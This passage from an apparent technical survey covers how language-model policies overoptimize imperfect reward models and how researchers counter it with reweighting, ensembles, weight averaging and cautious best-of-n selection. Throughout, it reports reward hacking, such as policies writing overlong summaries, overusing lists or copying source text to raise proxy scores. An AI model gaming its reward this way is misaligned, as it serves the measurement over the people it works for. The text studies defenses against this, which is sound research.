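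In the main experiments, a gold reward model with eight billion parameters labeled about 278,000 pairs of responses. It also judged how often the final policy's responses beat reference responses:

| Task and language model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
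| Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The procedure beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every row, though by much less on the chatbot task. Only the first row averages several runs (three, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points). The large gain for Pythia 2.8B partly reflects a weak baseline, since direct preference optimization reached 64.8% with the same model. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 62.9% with two stages and 70.4% with three.

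### Why the weights need flattening

Importance weighting is correct on average, but a few comparisons can end up with most of the weight. The effective sample size measures the damage. It is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 comparisons have weight 100 and the other 990 have weight 1. The weights sum to 1,990 and their squares to 100,990, so the effective sample size is 1,990²/100,990, or about 39. The developer has paid for 1,000 labels but gets the precision of about 39 equally weighted ones, and a single wrong label among the ten heavily weighted pairs would have a large effect. Ackermann and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the retrained model's estimation error that grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight doubles, keeping the bound the same takes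 roughly four times as many comparisons.

Language models produce weights much larger than 100 because small changes in the probability of each token multiply across a response. If a policy becomes 5% more likely to write each token of two 100-token responses, the weight of the pair is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore shrink the weights. They first replace p₀ in the denominator with the mixture 0.9p₀ + 0.1p, so that no weight can exceed 10. Then they raise the result to the power 0.001. This reintroduces some bias in exchange for lower variance, and it usually leaves the weights nearly equal. The maximum weight becomes 10^0.001, or about 1.0023, so no comparison can count more than 0.23% extra. A pair that has become a million times less likely counts only 1.4% less. To lose 10% of its weight, a pair must become about 10⁴⁶ times less likely, which is possible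 for long responses but requires a large change in the policy.

They suggest that for responses of 106 tokens, an exponent of 0.001 roughly turns the ratio for a whole response into its geometric mean per token. That mean would require an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.0094, so their weights are much flatter than the geometric mean would give. The win rates also don't clearly depend on the exponent. Without the mixture, they were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% for exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 64.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

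### How much the reweighting contributes

With weights so close to equal, the improvement might come from other parts of the procedure. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of those parts separately, using Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries:

| Procedure | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Resetting the optimizer and the network that predicts rewards | 60.0% |
| Moving the KL reference, with the original reward model | 67.5% |
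| Full procedure, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full procedure, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference alone raised the win rate by 7.9 points. The full procedure, which also uses reweighting, added another 1.1 points with two stages and 4.2 with three. Each figure comes from a single run. Judging by the repeated runs, a single run has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the difference between two would have a standard deviation of about 3.5. The extra gain from reweighting could therefore be due to chance.

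Moving the reference weakens the KL penalty, since the policy can drift further from the base policy at each stage. But this does not seem to be the whole explanation, because ordinary reinforcement learning did not match the full procedure even after the researchers tuned its KL penalty.

The comparison also lacks a version that retrains the reward model with equal weights. Retraining can change a reward model's errors even if the data are the same, as Eisenstein and colleagues found when they varied only the random seed. A policy that had learned to exploit the first model's errors might lose that advantage under the retrained one. The language-model experiments are therefore good evidence for the whole procedure but weak evidence for the reweighting. The best evidence for reweighting is the two-dimensional toy problem, where the researchers used the weights without flattening.

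### Responses missing from the old data

Importance weights can only change how much an existing comparison counts. If the new policy writes a kind of response that does not appear in the old data, there are no comparisons of such responses to reweight.

This can happen because a dataset of realistic size can miss very rare kinds of responses. In the earlier length example, putting all the weight on the 200- and 300-word answers would still give a line that predicts a reward of 13.5 at 700 words, when the true reward is 3.5. In theory this should not happen, because the base policy, like ordinary language models in general, gives some probability to everything the new policy might write, as the derivation requires.

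The effective sample size may not reveal this problem. If the policy has moved entirely to new kinds of responses, all the old comparisons may have tiny weights of similar size. The effective sample size could still be close to the full 1,000, because it doesn't change when every weight is multiplied by the same number. The average weight before any flattening is more informative. With unlimited data from the base policy it equals 1, so an average far below 1 suggests that the new policy mostly writes responses missing from the old data.

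### Five other corrections

One approach is to train a reward model to represent labeled and unlabeled data in the same way. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this with a method called DIAL. A second output of the reward model, the critic, learns to tell the two kinds of data apart, while the rest of the network learns representations that make this difficult and also learns from the labeled comparisons as usual. With labels only in English, DIAL raised average accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese from 62.1% to 66.1%. With ten labeled safety examples, it raised accuracy on the full dataset from 84.5% to 92.0%. When the researchers trained on short pieces of student arguments and tested on whole essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human grades from 0.51 to 0.56, far below the 0.86 they reached with labeled essays. DIAL matches the two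 datasets as a whole, so it can match good responses in one with bad responses in the other. Wu and Choudhury describe a task that rewards picking the odd one out. If the labeled data contain a vegetable among fruits and the new data a fruit among vegetables, the model can align fruits with vegetables and learn the wrong rule.

After a policy changes, a reward model may also give nearly equal scores to all of its responses. Dou, Liu and colleagues address this problem in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment Through Meta-Learning* (2025). Their method, MetaRM, alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the reward model to widen the score gaps between the new policy's responses to the same prompt, and the second makes an ordinary training update on the old labeled comparisons. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) explains that this favors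 updates from the old comparisons that also help separate the new responses. In an earlier version of the work, *MetaRM* (2024), an ordinary reward model's score gaps on new responses were mostly between 0 and 0.2, and a gap of 0.2 implies only 55% confidence that the higher-scored response is better. MetaRM widened the gaps without reducing accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original dataset. But the new responses have no labels, so wider gaps are not necessarily more accurate. If the model ranks two of these responses wrongly, the first step can make it more confident in the mistake.

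A reward model can also use information from inside the policy. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give it the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes as it processes a response. During reinforcement learning, their method, R2M, repeatedly retrains only the small components that combine these numbers with the reward model's own representation and produce the score. R2M has no new human labels, so it treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. On Reddit summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on a standard preference dataset rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. Replacing the hidden states with random noise made the policy worse than ordinary reinforcement learning did, so they evidently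 contain useful information. The self-made labels are still a risk, because if a response that exploits the reward model gets the highest score, R2M will train the model to keep preferring it.

Dou, Chen and colleagues found in *Lost in the Context* that some reward models pay too little attention to the prompt. The training data can encourage this. *RRM* (2024) points out that if the longer response wins 80% of the comparisons, a model can be right 80% of the time just by counting tokens. In *DARM*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a term to the training objective that rewards conditional mutual information between the prompt and the score, which is how much the prompt reveals about the score once the response is fixed. They report more accurate scores than strong baselines on both familiar and new data, and better policies after reinforcement learning. However, a score can depend on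 the prompt in ways that don't help. Changing the constant C(x) from prompt to prompt can increase the mutual information without changing any ranking, so the model still has to learn from the ordinary preference loss which dependence matters.

The last of these corrections changes the scoring layer directly. Most reward models calculate the score as w · h, where h is a list of numbers representing the prompt and response and w (here not an importance weight) is a fixed list of coefficients. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, collect pairs that consist of a good response and a flawed rewrite of similar length, such as a legal answer without its necessary caveats. For each type of flaw, they take the pairs in which the reward model prefers the flawed version and average the difference in h. They then remove from w the part that points in these directions:

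w_new = w − α · (projection of w onto the directions).

At α = 1 the score no longer responds to those directions, and larger values reverse the old preference. In tests of eight reward models, with α between 1.1 and 2.5, the edit raised the rate at which they preferred the good response by an average of 21.1 points on the targeted flaws. Fine-tuning on the same pairs helped much less. On untargeted flaws, the change ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 4.4. The edit requires only about 20 matched pairs for each type of flaw, but someone has to discover the flaw first.

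### What a developer must know in advance

The choice of method depends largely on what the developer knows and can access. For example, a developer who uses a public preference dataset often can't calculate importance weights, because the responses came from many systems whose probabilities are unavailable. An earlier method, weighted preference optimization, avoids this problem by using only the new policy's probabilities to weight each pair. Ackermann and colleagues show that this weighting is correct only if the old policy gave every response the same probability.

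| Method | Data or access required | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Length calibration | A batch of scored responses | Length is a source of bias, and quality does not depend on it |
| Importance weighting | Old and new policies' probabilities for every response in the preference data | The old data contain responses like the new ones, and prompts and preferences have not changed |
| DIAL | Unlabeled examples of the new data | The same qualities make a response good in both datasets |
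| MetaRM | Several new responses to each prompt | The reward model already ranks most of them correctly |
| R2M | The policy's hidden states during training | The highest-scoring response to a prompt is usually better than the lowest-scoring one |
| DARM | The original preference data | The reward model neglects the prompt |
| HARVE | The scoring layer and matched pairs for each known flaw | The directions removed carry little information about real quality |

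## Combining reward models and scoring cautiously

Every correction that reuses old labels depends on an assumption that the developer may be unable to check. A more modest approach is to detect doubtful scores and lower them. One way is to train an ensemble of several reward models and combine their scores. Ensembles reduce reward hacking when the models make different mistakes, but they don't help with mistakes that all the models share. Other methods use a single reward model cautiously, and how well they work depends on how cautious the developer makes them.

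### What disagreement reveals

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to agree wherever those comparisons determine the answer. Elsewhere, the scores depend on incidental details such as the random seed, so they differ from model to model. In the earlier length example, the two curves that fitted all three training lengths perfectly give scores of 15.5 and −8.5 at 700 words, and a developer who saw both would know not to trust either.

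The straight-line reward model is a harder case because the fitted lines agree almost perfectly at 700 words even though they are all wrong there. However many lines the developer fits to plentiful data from those three lengths, each predicts a reward of about 15.7, which is about 12 points too high.

To see why, write model i's error on a response as s + eᵢ, where s is the part that all the models have in common. The gap between that model's score and the ensemble's average score is

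eᵢ − (average of all the e's).

The shared error s has canceled, so no measure of disagreement can detect it. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, although disagreement is still a warning sign.

An early attempt to use disagreement between language reward models came from Gleave and Irving, who used it to choose which comparisons people should label. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), this worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too similar because all came from the same pretrained language model.

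### Rules for combining scores

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 2.0, 1.8, −0.5, 1.9 and 0.3. Response B gets 0.9 from every model.

| Rule | Combined score of A | Combined score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean: the average score | 1.10 | 0.90 | A |
| Median: the middle score | 1.80 | 0.90 | A |
| Minimum: the lowest score | −0.50 | 0.90 | B |
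| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.09 | 0.90 | B |

The median leaves out the two low scores for A, while the minimum leaves out the other three. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean uses all five scores, but it can lower the combined score when one model's score rises. If one model's score for B rises by a point and the others stay the same, the mean rises by 0.2 and the standard deviation by 0.4, so B's combined score falls by 0.2.

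Of the four rules, only the mean ranks responses to a prompt the same way whatever the arbitrary constants C(x) are, because they add the same amount to every response's average score.

None of these rules helps when all the models make the same error. Suppose a long response C is worth only 0.5, but all five models overrate it by 1.5 points because of its length. Every model gives it 2.0, so its combined score is 2.0 under all four rules, and it beats both A and B.

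Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, subtract λ times the variance from the mean score, instead of a multiple of the standard deviation. The variance of A's scores is 1.03, so A gets 0.59 and ranks below B if λ is 0.5, but gets 1.00 and ranks above B if λ is 0.1. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

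*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) presents such rules as versions of one idea, pessimism, and proposes a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over scores instead of a single number. One of its two derivations considers how low the average score could fall if the distribution were somewhat wrong, with a cost τ for each nat of KL divergence from the original. This kind of problem has a standard solution:

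cautious score = −τ · log(average of exp(−r/τ)).

The formula approaches the mean when τ is very large and the minimum when τ is very small. For large τ, it is close to the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2τ), which is the rule Coste and colleagues use. These rules therefore differ mainly in how cautious they are. Response A, for example, scores 1.05 at τ = 10 and beats B, but scores 0.57 at τ = 1 and loses.

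### Success with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a gold-model experiment like that of Gao and colleagues. They used the scores of a seven-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained five small reward models on the same data, starting from the same pretrained language model. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

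In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter models reached a final gold score about 30% higher than the average for single models with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance showed no overoptimization. Taking the mean did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, because one model with a very high score can still raise the average.

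In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance across the reward models reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score.

As the theory predicts, the policy trained on the mean score also moved toward responses on which the models disagreed, and the variance penalty discouraged this. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but only by about 20% when it optimized the score with the penalty. Ensembles of three models did noticeably worse than ensembles of four, but adding a fifth made little difference in most cases.

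### Less success with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels for two of their three tasks and compared two types of ensemble. In a fine-tuning ensemble, five reward models start from the same pretrained language model, as in the work of Coste and colleagues. In a pretraining ensemble, each starts from a different language model, which the researchers pretrained with its own seed. They drew both types from the 25 reward models they had built at each size to study how much seeds matter.

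Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest models chose Reddit summaries by best-of-n, a larger reward model trained on the same data scored a single model's choice above an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for a pretraining ensemble, both using the mean score. The rule for combining scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum was worse overall, though the more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with smaller models on Reddit summaries.

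Reinforcement learning still led to reward hacking. The larger reward model's scores fell during optimization against many single reward models and some fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, they fell only when the members were the smallest models. PaLM 2, a separate language model, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model.

The ensembles also shared their members' biases. Policies trained against an ensemble overused lists and wrote overlong Reddit summaries, just as policies trained against single models did. They also copied much more text from the posts. In the news task, which rewarded factual accuracy, every member gave higher scores to short summaries with few numbers, and so did the ensemble. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Ensembling brought only small gains there, and separate pretraining added almost nothing.

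### Why the results differ

Pretraining cannot explain why Coste and colleagues had more success, because they used the weaker type of ensemble. The labels probably matter more. A gold-model experiment treats the gold model's shortcuts as true reward, so it doesn't count them as errors when all five small models learn them. The random label flips don't create a consistent preference for length or lists either. Most of the remaining errors come from limited data, limited model size and chance. Averaging or cautious scoring can reduce the part of these errors that differs between models.

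Human labels contain patterns that all the models can learn and apply too broadly. This probably explains why PaLM 2, which had not learned from those labels, detected more hacking than the larger reward model trained on them.

The amount of optimization also differed. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score throughout each run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies roughly to convergence at several strengths of KL penalty, and point out that a policy partway through a run may not yet have reached the highest score possible at its KL divergence. The two teams also used different tasks and models, so we can't attribute the difference in their results to any one cause.

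Pretraining several models separately is expensive. A developer might get similar diversity at lower cost by building the reward models on several public language models from different developers, but would first have to put the reward models' scores on a common scale.

### Merging several models into one

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times as much computation per score as a single model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging each weight across the models instead of averaging their scores, which gives a single reward model of ordinary size. It fine-tunes the models from one pretrained language model with different learning rates, dropout settings and data orders, and starts them from different checkpoints of an earlier training stage.

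It is surprising that this works at all, because a neural network's output is not linear in its weights. Consider two tiny networks with two hidden units each. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces negative results with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds up the products.

| | First unit: input weight, output weight | Second unit: input weight, output weight | Output for input x |
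|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| Network 2 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Average of the weights | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, and averaging their weights then produces a network that no longer computes that function. Shared pretraining prevents this by keeping the fine-tuned models close enough that their units still correspond. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging the weights of such models gave a model at least as accurate as the separate models were on average. This does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights.

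A policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, according to the experiment's automatic stand-in for human preference. Averaging up to ten models delayed the fall in quality but did not prevent it.

Ramé and colleagues also argue that averaging weights handles mislabeled data better than averaging scores does. Each model memorizes wrong labels in its own way, so averaging the weights weakens what it memorized and keeps what the models have in common, including any shared preference for long answers. Weight averaging also requires the models to share pretraining, which made ensembles less diverse in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. And because the merged model gives only one score, the developer can't see disagreement unless the separate models are still available.

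In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the variety inside a single model. They copy its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, into eight "experts". One expert is always active and has a fixed weight of 0.75. For each token, a router also activates two, four or six of the other seven, which share the remaining weight. After training the model on preference data, they merge the experts back into one set of layers. They use 1,000 of the training comparisons to choose how much each of the seven contributes.

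Training took about two hours, compared with one for an ordinary reward model and four for an ensemble of four. The merged model was as fast as the ordinary one, while the ensemble took four times as long. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, versions trained with four or six active experts generally reached higher gold scores than the ensembles or a weight-averaged model. Gold scores still declined after their peak.

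The evidence is weaker than these comparisons suggest. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it could share their errors. Several of the ordinary reward models were also very poor. One was right on only 44.6% of comparisons about helpfulness, which is worse than guessing. With another base model, the ordinary reward model was right on 65.8% of these comparisons and the best merged model on only 67.2%. When GPT-4.1 nano compared policies, the six-expert version beat the one trained on an ensemble's mean score 22.0% of the time, lost 17.6% of the time and otherwise tied.

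### Why best-of-n degrades

A developer with only one reward model can still be cautious in choosing among its highest-scoring responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how well any such method can do. Let ε² be the average squared error of the scores on the base policy's responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as probable as it was under the base policy. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that

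average size of the error in the chosen response ≤ ε · √n.

The reward model in the earlier example was exactly right except that it gave ten extra points to one response in a thousand, so ε is about 0.32. With n = 100, the bound is 3.2 points and the actual average error is about 0.95. With n = 1,000, the bound is 10 and the actual average error is about 6.3. The same reward model produces a larger error because a larger n makes the draws more likely to include one of its mistakes.

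A small n has a different cost, because the draws may not include a good response. How large n must be depends on the base policy's coverage. For a better policy π* that the developer would like to match, Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as

V = the average, over responses y drawn from π*, of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x).

If π* always gives the same excellent response, and the base policy gives it one time in 50, then V is 50. A low V means good coverage. Selection methods can rarely choose a response that the base policy almost never produces.

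Up to constant factors, the true reward that best-of-n loses compared with π* is at most

R · V · log(R/ε) / n + ε · √n,

where R is the largest possible reward and n is large enough for the draws to cover π*'s responses. The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. With the best n, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-n cannot do better. They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss much below ε · √V. If ε is 0.001, then ε^(2/3) is 0.01, so for a policy with good coverage the gap between these two rates can be a factor of ten.

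### Caution with one reward model

Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, closes this gap. It has two settings, the number of draws N and a degree of caution β:

1. Draw N responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, (score − t)/β) over these responses is 1. This quantity is the weight of each response.
3. Go through N more draws in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.
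4. If all N fail, return one additional draw.

A response's probability then rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially with the score. Suppose the base policy gives a response with a score of 10 once in a thousand draws, and all its other responses score 0.

| Method | How often it returns the response that scores 10 |
|---|---|
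| Base policy | 0.1% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% |
| Exact optimum with a KL penalty, β = 1 | 96% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 1, large N | 1.1% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.01, large N | 100% |

The table shows how strongly an exponential rule reacts to one extreme score, although the same β sets a different strength of penalty in each method.

Once N is larger than roughly R/β, with an additional logarithmic factor, the loss of true reward compared with π* is at most, up to constants,

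ε · √V + β · V + ε²/β.

Setting β = ε/√V makes all three terms equal to ε · √V, which matches the best possible guarantee. N does not appear in the bound, so drawing more responses cannot push the true reward below the guaranteed level. However, the developer usually doesn't know ε or V and must choose β by experiment.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on questions with checkable answers. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single response from the language model Phi-3-Mini. The margins of error are about 1 point for the school problems and 4 points for the competition problems.

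| Reward model | School math, best-of-8,192 | School math, InferenceTimePessimism | Competition math, best-of-8,192 | Competition math, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Caution clearly helped with the weakest reward model on school problems, where best-of-n did worse than a single draw. Most of the other differences are within the margins of error. The comparison also favors the new algorithm, because the team reported results for the algorithm's best β but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A smaller n might have closed much of the gap. The team suggests that the choice of task partly explains the small differences. When every answer is either right or wrong, the theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen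 n is already close to optimal.

### When caution costs too much

In the example with one response in a thousand, the cautious setting helps if the score of 10 is a mistake, but if the response really is excellent, a developer who sets β = 1 will almost never get it. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that the right amount of caution depends on how many responses score near the top, which varies from prompt to prompt.

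They scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and model the share of responses within u of the top as u^(1/κ). With κ at 0.5, which they call a light tail, 1% of responses score above 0.9. With κ at 2, a heavy tail, about 32% do. When high scores are rare, their analysis favors the exponential weighting of a KL penalty, because a cautious rule would seldom pick the few best responses. When high scores are common, seeking the very highest brings less gain, and their analysis favors linear weighting like that of InferenceTimePessimism.

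Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates κ for each prompt from the highest-scoring responses, and then gives each response the weight

[1 + (α − 1) · score/λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ sets how strongly scores count. The exponent α is close to 1 for a light tail, which makes the weighting nearly exponential, and close to 2 for a heavy tail, which makes it nearly linear. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under exponential weighting, 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2.

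On mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, the true reward under best-of-n typically rose and then fell as n increased to 1,024. The cautious method stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than the cautious method and avoided the later fall seen with best-of-n. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 responses and that their formula for turning κ into α is a heuristic.

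A deeper limitation is that κ describes the scores but not their errors. A rare high score could belong to an excellent answer or to one that exploits the reward model, and the distribution has the same shape either way. The analysis represents the reward model's quality by its average error on the base policy's responses, which is a poor guide to its error on the few highest-scoring ones.

### Fitting the combination to trusted labels

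Researchers can use a small number of trusted labels to decide how much weight to give each score. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine the scores of several models in a weighted sum. To choose the weights, they take 200 questions whose answers they can check, draw up to 200 responses to each, and adjust the weights so that the responses the combined score favors are correct as often as possible.

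The weights can be negative. In one multiple-choice test, the researchers paired a language model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could control. When the reward model's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, its fitted weight became negative, so a high reward-model score counted against an answer.

The team also derived how much correlated errors limit an ensemble. In a simplified case with two possible answers and m equally good models, any two of which have correlation η, the combined accuracy is

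Φ(√(m / (σ² · (1 + η(m − 1))))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ² measures how noisy each model is. With σ = 1, one model is right 84% of the time. Five uncorrelated models together are right 99% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 they reach only 90%, and even an unlimited number would reach only 92%. In general, no number of models with correlation η can do better than 1/η independent ones.

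*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, citing work by Chen, notes that correlations between pairs of models don't fully describe the risk that all of them are wrong together. Suppose each of three models is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. All three could be wrong together anywhere from never to a quarter of the time.

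In an experiment on school mathematics, four small language models each scored responses by the probability they assigned to the text. One of the models also generated the candidate responses. The table gives the average accuracy of the selected answers.

| Model writing the responses | Single response | Equal weights | Best simple best-of-n | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
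| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Weighting the scorers equally did worse than the best simple alternative in every row, and by four to seven points in the first three. Adding weak scorers to a strong one can therefore reduce accuracy. Fitted weights gained one to three points over that alternative, except when the strongest model wrote the responses. The scorers were not reward models trained on human comparisons, and Wang and colleagues tested only small models on questions with checkable answers. For advice or creative writing, people would have to supply the 200 sets of labels.

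Fitted weights are better suited to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning. In best-of-n the candidates always come from the base policy, so new candidates resemble the ones used to fit the weights, at least while n stays near the number of responses per question in the calibration set. In reinforcement learning the policy moves away from those responses, so weights that were right at the start can become wrong.

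## Choosing how hard to optimize

Ensembles and cautious selection rules can delay overoptimization, but a developer must still decide how many responses to draw, or how far to let reinforcement learning move the policy. More optimization makes better use of what the reward model has learned, until it starts to exploit the model's errors. Theory roughly predicts how the best amount of optimization grows with the amount of data, but to find that amount for a particular reward model, the developer has to measure the true reward at several optimization strengths.

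### How the true reward rises and falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used their gold-model experiment to trace the true reward over whole runs. They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the base policy. Two simple formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

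Both formulas measure the true reward relative to the base policy's average. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β how strongly further optimization reduces the reward. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well. The formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite.

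With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here only for illustration, best-of-n gives these results:

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Any number of draws n from 17 to about 2,800 gives at least 90% of the maximum, so a developer who is unsure can choose a number near the low end and save most of the computation while giving up little reward.

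The reinforcement learning curve is harder to use for prediction because its peak, at d = exp(α/β − 1), is very sensitive to the ratio of the two coefficients. The peak comes at 7.4 nats if α/β is 2, and at 55 nats if it is 3.

Larger reward models allowed more optimization. Under both methods, β fell smoothly as reward model size increased, and in reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size. More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for their effect. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from the same reward model, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

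### What a KL penalty adds to early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Whatever the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy. A stronger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, which a developer could also have reached by stopping the run early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how much the policy changes in each update, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

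*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares several restraints after tuning the strength of each. A KL penalty worked reasonably well, while training without any restraint usually improved only modestly on the starting policy. Moving the penalty's reference policy during training sometimes worked better than keeping it fixed. Gradient regularization, which penalizes large training gradients, usually gave the best results, and its advantage was largest with weak reward models. A KL penalty is therefore a reasonable default but probably not the best restraint.

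A KL limit that works for one optimization method may not suit another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and they warned against using KL divergence to compare the two. A policy can move far from the base policy without affecting the reward. For example, if the base policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", always using "Sure" adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence and improves nothing. A small, targeted change can improve the score much more, or do much more harm. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the scores at first and later peaked at a higher gold score.

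### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive the missing formula for the effect of data. They imagine a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The base policy picks among the suitable responses without regard to their reward, so its average is μ. For any policy within K nats of the base policy that uses M comparisons, they prove that

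gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K comes from a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the base policy. Let f be t times the reward's lead over μ, for some positive number t. Since the base policy's rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

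gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

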